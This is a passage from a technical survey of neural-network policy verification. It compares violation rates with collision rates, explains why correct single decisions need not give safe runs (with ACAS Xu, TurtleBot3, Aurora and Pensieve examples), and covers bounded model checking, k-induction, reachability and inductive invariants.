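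Those regions consisted of 2,462 boxes, too many for a person to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced RF-ProVe to describe such regions with fewer boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs and uses them to train many shallow decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes. It keeps the boxes that contain only inputs from the desired region. If a box contains too few inputs, RF-ProVe tests it with more random ones. On two of the three reinforcement-learning tasks, this check reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from about 3.5% to 0.3%.

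The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reproduces their comparison of four methods. Coverage is the share of the desired region that the returned boxes contain, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that lies outside that region. The survey leaves out the number of boxes, so that figure comes from the original paper.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
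| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352.21 | 131 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 | 15 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 | 122 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 | 15 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 | 66 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 | 72 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 | 22 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 | 97 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 | 440 |
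| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 | 42 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 | 1,002 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 | 4,929 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 | 136 |

VCAS gives aircraft vertical advisories, LunarLander simulates a spacecraft landing, and in Dubins rejoin one aircraft has to join another in formation. PREMAP uses sound bounds, so its boxes never extend outside the region and it has no error.

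The researchers set a coverage target of 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for the other two tasks, so small differences above the target mean little. The large differences are on Dubins rejoin, where PREMAP and ε-ProVe missed the target and RF-ProVe reached it with far fewer boxes. ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on CartPole and LunarLander.

The survey calls the regions in this comparison unsafe, but in the original experiments they are the inputs for which a chosen action scores highest, such as pushing the cart left while the pole rotates in a given direction. That action may well be correct, so the comparison measures how well the tools map a region, not how safe the policies are.

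### Violation rates and collisions

A violation rate is a more useful measure of safety if networks with lower rates also cause fewer accidents. Corsi and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a version of ACAS. They selected six networks with very different violation rates from many that had reached the maximum reward in training. The rates were for their two broad rules, one for each side, against turning towards a nearby intruder.

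| Violation rate on the two rules | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| About 50% | 14.21% |
| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |

A seventh network, which satisfied all 15 of the original ACAS properties, had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%. The network identified using two simple rules did almost as well as this one, which met a much longer specification.

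Corsi and colleagues calculated the collision rates by taking dangerous situations from an existing dataset, which lists the correct action for each, and comparing the networks' actions with those. They did not simulate flights, so the right-hand column is closer to a rate of wrong decisions in dangerous situations. Some of the agreement between the columns is unsurprising, because turning towards a nearby intruder will usually count as a mistake in both.

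The experiment also tested only six networks, one at each violation rate, so it does not show how much collision rates vary among networks with the same violation rate. The two rates are not proportional either. Lowering the violation rate from 40% to 30% reduced the estimated collision rate by about an eighth, while lowering it from 10% to 5% reduced the estimate by four-fifths. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that networks with the same reward can differ greatly in safety. All six networks had earned the maximum reward, but the highest estimated collision rate was about 20 times the lowest.

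### Changes during training

The safe rate can fall while the success rate stays high. In 2020, Corsi and colleagues tracked both over five training runs for each task. The TurtleBot3's safe rate dropped around episode 25,000, after many successful episodes. At that point, the robot was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The robot arm showed a similar pattern, but CartPole did not. In the 2021 experiments, the safe rate also dropped late in training for both robots.

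Early in training, the safe rate was high for a different reason. The agents mostly stayed still or moved around near their starting position, so they rarely chose a forbidden action. A high safe rate therefore isn't evidence that an agent can do its task, so developers also have to consider the success rate. They also have reason to measure several saved versions of a network instead of automatically deploying the last one.

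The violating regions can also move during training. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained agents to reach a target on a grid without hitting obstacles. They mapped the violating inputs of versions saved 20 episodes apart and found that the regions had shifted, even though the versions performed about equally well. Retraining an agent on its known violations may therefore remove one violating region and create another.

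The same study found higher violation rates in larger networks. On the grid, the average rose from 0.09% with two layers of 32 neurons to 0.20% with six layers of 256. For a robot navigating without a map, it rose from 1.69% to 4.59%. Each average covers only the four best networks of that size, and the navigation results varied widely. These findings are a reason to try a small network first, but they don't prove that size causes the violations.

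### Whether the rate bounds the chance of failure

The violation rate can be higher or lower than the actual probability of failure, because some states are more likely than others. An agent with a violation rate of 1% may therefore fail more than 1% of the time. Corsi and colleagues gave this reason in 2020, when they wrote that the rate usually represents "an upper or lower bound". In 2021, they incorrectly called it an upper bound.

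The violation rate gives every part of the box equal weight, but an agent visits some parts far more often than others. For example, a robot that always drives close to a wall on its left may receive readings that occupy less than 1% of a box covering every possible combination of distances. If the property fails for all of those readings and nowhere else, every decision the robot makes is a violation, yet the violation rate is below 1%. The rate can also be above 99% for a robot that never violates the property, if the property fails everywhere in the box except on the readings the robot receives.

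An upper bound requires a further assumption about how concentrated the visits are. If no part of the box receives more than c times the visits it would get under equal weighting, then

probability of a violation per decision ≤ c × violation rate

Suppose the visited states are spread evenly over 1% of the box. Then c is 100, and a violation rate of 0.1% guarantees only that at most 10% of decisions are violations. In most applications nobody knows c, and it changes when the policy or its surroundings change.

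The evidence for the 2021 claim was a comparison from CartPole. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent rarely visited states where it would break the rule. This is plausible for a trained agent, because training corrects mistakes mainly in the states the agent visits. The result does not establish a bound for other agents, or for the same agent in conditions that lead it to different states.

In the grid experiment, Corsi, Amir and their co-authors tested 25 agents for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions, yet the agents had violation rates of 0.05% to 0.09%. The researchers used a formal verifier to measure these rates because CountingProVe gives poor estimates below about 1%. When they started agents near the violating inputs, about 1% to 2% of the runs ended in a collision.

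The navigating robot collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary test runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that began near violating inputs. The increase came mainly from each network's own errors. Violating inputs tend to be close to obstacles, which could also cause more collisions, so the researchers started four other agents near the first agent's violating inputs. These agents collided in only 1% to 3% of runs.

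For two of the five navigation agents, the ordinary collision rate was higher than the violation rate (2% against 1.4%, and 1% against 0.8%). Both differences are within the reported variation between tests. The collision rate is also a share of runs, while the violation rate is a share of inputs, and the properties did not cover every way to collide. The figures therefore don't disprove a bound on violations per decision, but they show that a violation rate cannot serve as an upper limit on the collision rate of a whole run.

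A correct bound for each decision can still permit frequent failures over a run. If every decision has a 0.1% chance of failure and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. An agent that decides once a second makes 1,000 decisions in less than 17 minutes. Real decisions are not independent, because each state follows from the one before, and failures often occur in clusters. If failures at the same average rate always came in groups of ten, the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions would be about 10%. The violation rate is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which state follows which.

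## Why correct single decisions do not add up to safe behaviour

Whether a policy does harm also depends on the order in which it visits states. A collision usually results from many decisions in a row, each of which may satisfy every rule, so a policy with a violation rate of zero can still crash. Explaining how requires a definition of safety that applies to a whole run, the sequence of states and actions produced when a policy acts in its environment.

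### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of property that a correct program must have. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "the robot never hits an obstacle". A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "the robot eventually reaches its target".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and a property as a set of runs. P is a safety property if, for every run that violates P, there is a step i such that

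every run that begins with s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ violates P

When a safety property is violated, the bad event happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. For a liveness property, any finite beginning of a run can still continue in a way that satisfies the property, so a robot that has wandered for an hour may still reach its target.

A recording of one collision therefore disproves a safety property, but no finite recording can disprove a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot reaches its target within 100 steps" is a safety property, because a robot that has not arrived by step 100 has failed for good. Many goals, such as reaching the target without hitting anything, combine both kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

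A decision property also defines a safety property of runs. Its bad event is a step at which the input lies in the box and the policy takes the forbidden action. If a verifier proves the decision property, that event never occurs in any run, whatever the environment does. But people want to prevent collisions, and it takes a further argument to show that ruling out the bad event also rules out collisions.

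### From rules to safety

That argument needs three premises:

1. Every decision satisfies the rules.
2. The rules cover every state in which a wrong action leads to harm.
3. In those states, satisfying the rules keeps the agent out of harm.

Harm can be delayed, so the premises have to cover more than the next step. A state is lost if no choice of actions is sure to prevent harm from then on. Premise 2 requires the rules to cover every state that is not lost but in which some action could lead to a lost state. Premise 3 requires every action the rules allow in those states to lead to a state that is not lost.

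Suppose the agent starts in a state that is not lost. If the rules cover that state, the agent takes an allowed action, and the next state is not lost either. If the rules don't cover it, no action there can lead to a lost state. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the agent never comes to harm.

A verifier that has only the network can check premise 1. The other two depend on how the environment responds to actions, and the network contains no description of that. Each premise can fail while the other two hold.

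### Decisions that break the rules

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained 780 policies for the TurtleBot3, using three algorithms and keeping only policies that succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. A turn rotates the robot on the spot, so only a forward move can cause a collision. Each of three rules forbids moving forward when an obstacle is too close in one direction (straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right) and the other directions are clear.

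Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one of these rules for some input. These include all 260 policies from the DDQN algorithm and 236 of the 260 from PPO, the best algorithm. Each violation is a situation in which the robot's next move causes a collision it could have avoided. Amir and colleagues ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that the faults were real.

Getting from rules to safety is mostly easy for this robot because it can always stop and turn. If the obstacles stand still, a robot that has not yet crashed can always avoid crashing. But the rules apply only when the other directions are clear, so none of them covers a robot with one wall ahead and another on its left. The lidar beams are also 30 degrees apart, which leaves about 10 centimeters between neighboring beams at a distance of 20 centimeters, so a thin pole can stand between them undetected.

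### Rules that apply too late

A car can't stop on the spot. Suppose the rule is that the car must brake whenever an obstacle is within 10 meters, and the network satisfies it without exception. The car travels at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) and brakes at 5 meters per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters

It has only 10, so it reaches the obstacle at

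√(20² − 2 × 5 × 10) = √300 ≈ 17.3 meters per second

Every decision the rule covers was correct. The mistake was to keep going at 40 meters, where the rule does not apply, and by 10 meters harm was already unavoidable. Premise 2 fails because the rule omits states in which a wrong action leads to harm.

The same rule is sufficient at speeds up to 10 meters per second, where the stopping distance is at most 10 meters, so tests in a parking lot would not reveal the problem.

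A correct rule has to take speed into account. If the car makes ten decisions per second and holds its speed unless it brakes, it must brake when

distance < v²/10 + v/10

where the last term is the distance it covers before its next decision. This limit is 42 meters at 20 meters per second and 0.2 meters at 1 meter per second. As with the robot's speed and distance, no single box matches this condition. A box with every speed up to 20 and every distance up to 42 meters would be safe, but a car at walking pace would then also have to stop about 42 meters from any wall, and it could never park.

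### Rules that allow harmful actions

Rules can also cover every relevant state and still permit the wrong action. Consider a point on a line at position x. At each step a controller chooses a number u, and the new position is

x′ = x + u

Harm means leaving the interval [−1, 1]. The rule is in standard form:

if x ∈ [−1, 1], then u ∈ [−0.5, 0.5]

The controllers u = −0.5x and u = +0.5x both satisfy it. From a start at 0.1, their positions are:

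| Step | u = −0.5x | u = +0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.759 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.139 |

One controller halves the distance to zero at every step and never leaves the box. The other increases that distance by half at every step and leaves the box at the sixth. Their outputs have exactly the same range over the box, so even computing the output intervals exactly cannot distinguish them.

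A different output interval for the whole box would not help. At x = 1 any positive u leaves the interval, and at x = −1 any negative u does, so the only safe choice is u = 0 everywhere. Two smaller boxes do work:

if x ∈ [0, 1], then u ∈ [−1, 0]

if x ∈ [−1, 0], then u ∈ [0, 1]

A controller that satisfies both rules always keeps the system within [−1, 1]. For example, adding a number between −1 and 0 to a position between 0 and 1 gives a position between −1 and 1. Rules about single decisions can therefore guarantee safe runs if they are derived from how the system moves.

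The guarantee also depends on that description being right. If the motor is five times as strong, the position changes according to x′ = x + 5u. The controller u = −0.5x then gives x′ = −1.5x, so the point swings from side to side and leaves at the sixth step. The network still satisfies both rules, so a verifier would return the same result as before.

A violation does not necessarily cause harm. The controller u = −0.9x breaks the original rule, because u is −0.9 at x = 1. Yet it brings x 90% closer to zero at every step, which is faster than the controller that satisfies the rule.

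### Avoiding every obstacle and never arriving

A policy that never moves forward satisfies all three collision rules for the TurtleBot3, but it never reaches a target. Amir and colleagues therefore also looked for failures of liveness. They could not state "the robot eventually reaches its target" as a query, because verifying it would require a map, and the robot has none. They searched instead for loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever.

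In the simplest loop, the robot turns left, then right, and its sensors return the same readings as at the start. The policy has no memory and no randomness, so the same readings always lead to the same action, and the robot repeats the two turns forever. A finite check can therefore disprove a liveness property by finding a repeated state, since that state determines the rest of the run. Other queries looked for full circles of twelve turns in the same direction.

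The verifier found the two-step loop in 619 of the 780 policies. Only 28 policies passed all three collision rules, and 26 of those could get stuck in some kind of loop. The remaining two passed all six checks, but one needed twice as much free space ahead as the other before it would move forward.

No single turn in such a loop is a mistake, since turning left or right can be a sensible way to look for a clear path. A rule that forbade either turn would also forbid it in runs where the robot later reaches its target.

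### Searching backward from a collision

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single evaluation of a network. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can still collide with an intruder.

In Bak and Tran's model, the system chooses an advisory once per second, and the aircraft turns at the corresponding rate until the next advisory. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' range. A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Bak and Tran studied encounters in which the altitudes are equal throughout, and encounters in which τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, counts down to zero.

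Their other assumptions favor the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed.
- Its sensors are perfect.
- It follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

Real conditions are harder, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be a minimum requirement.

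Following every possible encounter forward would waste most of the effort on harmless ones. Bak and Tran worked backward:

1. Divide all the collision states into cells by position, heading, the two speeds, the last advisory and the type of encounter. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly which states one second earlier could have led to it under that last advisory.
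3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks actually issue that advisory.
4. Repeat the process from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in that cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, an encounter that starts there ends in a collision.

Checking what the networks advise across a whole set of states would normally require a verifier. Bak and Tran avoided this by quantizing the system, that is, rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can run it on each one that matters, so the method works for networks of any size or design.

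The quantized system differs from the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision on the original networks without rounding. If the collision did not recur, they halved the grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this process eventually yields either a collision in the original system or a proof that a quantized system is safe, though such a proof does not extend to the original.

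### The collisions

The first search usually found collisions in less than a minute, and they recurred on the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four collisions in detail, two of them from later searches restricted to faster own aircraft or slower intruders:

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Altitude | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 1,100 | Equal | The aircraft turns back into the intruder's path |
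| 140 | 1,113 | Equal | The aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide |
| 111 | 390 | Equal | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |
| 964 | 1,198 | Converging over 75 seconds | The aircraft turns right for more than a minute |

Bak and Tran find the turn into the intruder's path particularly concerning. The intruder approaches from almost directly behind at nearly ten times the aircraft's speed. The starting values in their trace imply that the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. But after seven "clear of conflict" advisories, the system advises a weak right turn and keeps advising right turns until the collision, which occurs 54 seconds after the first turn began, with the aircraft 253.5 feet apart.

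None of the ten properties covers any decision in this run. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" when an intruder is far enough away, but the box Katz and colleagues gave it includes only intruders on almost exactly the opposite heading. This intruder was flying in nearly the same direction as the aircraft. The remaining properties apply to much closer intruders or to other networks. Premise 2 therefore fails, and a set of networks could satisfy all ten properties and still give this advice.

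When the aircraft turns immediately and still collides, a different turn would probably have avoided the collision. The collision comes 56 seconds after the first turn. In that time, a weak left turn and a weak right turn would take the aircraft to positions more than 9,000 feet apart, which cannot both be within 500 feet of the intruder. Bak and Tran suggest extending the networks' range beyond 60,760 feet so that the aircraft can turn earlier, but this may not be necessary.

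The sudden switch from weak left to strong right is likely caused by how the network receives angles. When an intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, its direction hardly changes, but its angle jumps from −π to π, from one end of the input range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause of the collision. A box for "intruder directly behind" would have the same problem, because it would need one interval at each end of the range.

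### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only cases where the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved that the quantized system has no collisions in these cases, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

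Besides the rounding and the favorable assumptions, the analysis is limited because the model checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran write that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the initial set to allow for movement between checks.

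At slightly lower speeds, from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and finer grids revealed a real collision at 964 feet per second. This collision only narrowly meets the definition, because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude.

The proof also provides a realistic case in which breaking a rule does no harm. Property 2, which most of the 45 networks violate, applies only when the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second. Its whole input box therefore lies within the speeds for which Bak and Tran proved the quantized system safe. A violation means that "clear of conflict" gets the worst score even though the intruder is distant and slow. The aircraft then makes an unnecessary turn, but under the model's assumptions this never leads to a collision.

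### Comparison with random simulation

To compare their approach with an earlier evaluation of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each type of encounter, with random starting conditions and the same favorable assumptions as before.

With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters, so simulation would almost certainly have revealed that the networks were unsafe. With converging altitudes, the average was only 0.07 per batch, so a single batch has about a 93% chance of containing no collision.

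Simulation was also misleading about which aircraft are at risk. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no aircraft faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When altitudes were converging, the highest collision speed was 343 feet per second in simulation and 964 in the backward search. Someone relying on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe for any aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second.

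These rates do not estimate real accident rates, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles evenly from the full operating range. The earlier evaluation, which used recorded flight patterns and included sensor errors, found a near-collision probability of about one in 10,000. Evaluations of this kind often compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce that number and still cause some new collisions, such as the one in which the aircraft turns back into the intruder's path.

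Bak and Tran's networks compress the table of an early prototype, so their findings do not apply directly to the ACAS Xu system that aviation bodies have since standardized. The findings also do not show whether the prototype's own table would have given the same advice.

### Other closed-loop analyses

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had already proved simpler versions safe in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They built two open-source systems modeled on early versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Their method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's analysis excludes. But the turning system has smaller networks and a shorter range than ACAS Xu, and the speeds are fixed at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Bak and Tran report that this analysis took 227 processor-hours,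 while they proved the quantized version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute.

Other studies examined the original networks from limited sets of starting positions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) extended interval methods to the closed loop. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the five networks for aircraft at equal altitudes, including the switching between networks. According to its abstract, the aircraft was safe "in every scenario proposed".

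Bak, who co-wrote that study, had already found collisions with the same five networks. Both results can be correct, because the proofs apply only to the chosen scenarios, while the backward search covers every starting position. A list of starting positions can leave out dangerous cases, just as a list of rules can. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed closed-loop test problems for verifiers and used random simulations to measure how close each problem is to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

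*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) analyses the networks for climbs and descents with no limit on the length of a run. There is one network for each previous advisory. Of the eight networks checked against intruders in level flight, two were safe and six were not. In one example, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two networks that were safe against level intruders also had counterexamples when the intruder could climb or descend.

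These findings seem to contradict the 2019 proof for the same kind of system. One possible reason is that Teuber and colleagues included every state in a region from which a collision is still avoidable, so a network can fail their test in states it would never bring the aircraft to. The test is still useful, because a pilot who ignores an advisory or an intruder that changes course could cause such a state.

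Another approach is to correct the network's mistakes while it runs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared a network's advice with the original table at every grid point and stored each disagreement in a small extra table, which the system consults first. Their networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the combined system matches it at every grid point. If the rules are the table's entries, this guarantees premise 1 at those points, but it does not show that the table itself keeps the aircraft apart.

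### The case for single-step rules

Despite these results, most policy verification still checks single decisions. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on still used the ten original ACAS Xu properties. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists more than a dozen step-wise tools, which it calls the most mature, and only three methods that analyze several steps.

One reason is that checking takes much longer as the number of steps grows. In the TurtleBot3 experiments, single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries took minutes, and twelve-step queries took hours. About 29% of the twelve-step queries had no answer after 12 hours. A developer can therefore check hundreds of policies against single-step rules in the time it may take to analyse one policy over many steps.

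Single-step rules also need no model of the environment, and for many robots no adequate model exists. Where one does, a closed-loop proof is only as reliable as the model. Bak and Tran's proof, for example, no longer holds if the intruder turns. A proof that a network never chooses "forward" for certain readings remains true in any building and at any speed, but whether this prevents collisions depends on the surroundings.

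The collision rules also exposed faults in 752 policies that had looked excellent in training. Across those policies and the three rules, the verifier found 2,126 violations, while a faster search that follows the network's gradients found 1,421. One counterexample is enough to reject a policy here because each violation is itself an avoidable collision. But a policy that passes has only satisfied premise 1, so developers can use the rules to discard bad policies but not to declare the remaining ones safe.

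Checking single decisions can establish safety over time if the rules come from a proof about the environment. Teuber and colleagues took a set of climb and descent choices that earlier work had proved safe for unlimited time, and derived from it a condition on each single decision. Their verifier then checked the networks against this condition one decision at a time. For the two networks that passed, this ruled out a collision with a level-flying intruder over a run of any length, as long as the encounter starts in the proven region and the network issues advisories other than "clear of conflict".

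## Specifications over whole runs, and how they are checked

Without an earlier safety proof like the one Teuber and colleagues used, the verifier has to analyse the closed loop, so the specification must describe the environment as well as the network. The usual description is a transition relation T(x, x′), which is true if the policy's action in state x can lead to state x′ one step later. A state may have several possible next states, because the action alone rarely determines how the environment responds. The specification also needs a set I of initial states and a set B of bad states, and it requires that no run starting in I enters B.

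### Unrolling the loop

The most direct method turns a run of fixed length into one large network. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, present a tool called whiRL that makes k copies of the policy network, one for each state of the run, and uses T to link each copy's input to the one before. An ordinary verifier then searches for states that satisfy

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))

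This is bounded model checking. A solution is a run that reaches a bad state. If there is no solution, every run is safe for its first k states, but later states may still be bad. For example, with the unsafe controller u = +0.5x from the previous section and a starting position anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1], the position is at most 0.759 after five steps, so a five-step search finds no bad state. A six-step search finds the run that reaches 1.139.

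One of whiRL's test cases is Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. Its 30 inputs are three statistics, such as packet delay, for each of its last ten decisions. At each step, the newest set of statistics replaces the oldest, so consecutive states share nine of their ten sets. T contains little beyond this constraint, so it allows almost any response from the internet.

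For liveness properties, whiRL searches for a loop of states in which the desired event never happens. It found one in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. It also checked whether Aurora eventually slows down when packet loss stays high, and found no counterexample with up to eight copies. Those queries took seconds for up to three copies, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. With nine copies, the query had not returned an answer after 24 hours.

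In the worst case, using k copies of a network with n neurons raises the number of cases to check from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora's network has only 48 neurons, so eight copies have 384, not many more than the 300 in a single ACAS Xu network. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of similar systems, covered only the shortest possible runs and loops, which amounts to checking single decisions.

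Eliyahu and colleagues also tested Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of each four-second piece of a streamed video. For every k from 2 to 8, they found a short video that Pensieve streams at the lowest resolution after the first piece, even though the connection is fast enough for a higher one. These results apply to modified versions of Aurora and Pensieve. The verifier did not support Aurora's original activation function, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. They also made Pensieve deterministic.

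### Proofs for runs of any length

A method called k-induction extends the search to runs of unlimited length. In the version that *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes for safety properties, the proof has two parts:

1. In every run from an initial state, the first k states are good.
2. Whenever k consecutive states are good, the next state is good too, wherever the sequence began.

The first bad state of a run would have to follow at least k good ones, and the second part rules that out.

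A larger k can help because it excludes histories that could never occur. Suppose a position must stay at or below 1, and each new position is half the position two steps earlier. The state is the current position and the previous one. With k = 1, the proof fails when the current position is 0 and the previous one is 10, because the next position is 5. With k = 2, the previous position must also have been at most 1, so the next one is at most 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

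Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction to whiRL. To prove liveness, meaning that a desired event eventually happens, they showed that no k consecutive states can all lack the event. They proved with k = 2, in a few seconds, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. The proof that it eventually lowers its rate under poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

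The first of these proofs seems to contradict the earlier study, which found a two-state loop where Aurora never raises its rate under excellent conditions. The two results cannot both be true of the same network with the same definition of "excellent", so the studies may have used separately trained networks or different thresholds.

For Pensieve, Amir and colleagues needed only k = 1, so the query is a single-step rule. The proof, which took about 20 minutes, shows that Pensieve doesn't request the highest resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. It covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds. A rule about one decision can therefore sometimes prove a claim about a whole run, if the rule holds in every state the run could contain.

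### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis handles the steps one at a time instead of solving them as one problem. It starts with a set that contains every initial state, computes a set that contains every possible state one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a bad state, every run is safe for the number of steps computed. Each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the error can grow.

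The overestimate grows quickly with boxes. For example, suppose the safe controller u = −0.5x acts on the system x′ = x + u, with x starting anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller's output lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5], because x′ always equals 0.5x. To get x′ = 1.5, the controller would have to output 0.5 at x = 1, but it outputs −0.5 there. Interval addition includes this case because the intervals don't record which action goes with which state. After ten steps, the computed interval is about [−57.7, 57.7], while every true position is within 0.001 of zero.

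Boxes also cause errors when the motion mixes state variables. If each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees about the origin, a square box centered there must be replaced by one with sides √2 times as long to contain the rotated states. After eight steps every state is back where it began, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long as the original.

Tools reduce these errors by describing sets in other ways. Linear bounds can express each later state in terms of the initial one, which in the first example gives x′ = 0.5x exactly. Zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, can rotate without growing. Taylor models describe the states by a polynomial plus a small error interval. Tools can also split the initial set and follow each part separately, which takes more computation.

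A physical system keeps moving between the network's decisions, so a continuous-time analysis has to enclose every state the system passes through, not only those at decision times.

### Inductive invariants

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps. An inductive invariant covers any number with a check of only one. It is a set V that meets three conditions:

- V contains every initial state.
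- V contains no bad state.
- If x is in V and T(x, x′) is true, then x′ is in V.

The first state of a run is in V, so the second is too, and so is every later state. Only the third condition involves the network, and checking it requires only one copy of the network.

For the controller u = −0.5x, V = [−1, 1] is an invariant. The interval [−1.5, 1.5] computed above cannot prove this because it does not fit inside V, but splitting V at zero does prove it. When x is in [0, 1], the controller's output lies in [−0.5, 0], so the next position lies in [−0.5, 1]. When x is in [−1, 0], the output lies in [0, 0.5], so the next position lies in [−1, 0.5]. Both ranges fit inside V. The two rules in the previous section, one for each half of the box, kept the point in [−1, 1] because they ensure the third condition for this V.

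Finding V is usually the hard part, because V must exclude every state from which harm is already unavoidable. For the braking car from the previous section, a suitable V contains the states where the distance is at least the v²/10 needed to stop. The car stays in V if it follows the speed-dependent braking rule from that section.

We can enforce this rule with a list of boxes by dividing the speeds up to 20 meters per second into 20 bands, each 1 meter per second wide. In a band whose fastest speed is v, the car must brake whenever the distance is at most v²/10 + v/10. In the fastest band, the car brakes at 42 meters, at most 4 meters earlier than necessary. In the slowest band, it brakes at 0.2 meters, so it can still park. If the brakes perform as assumed and the car never speeds up, these 20 interval rules ensure it stops in time from any state in V.

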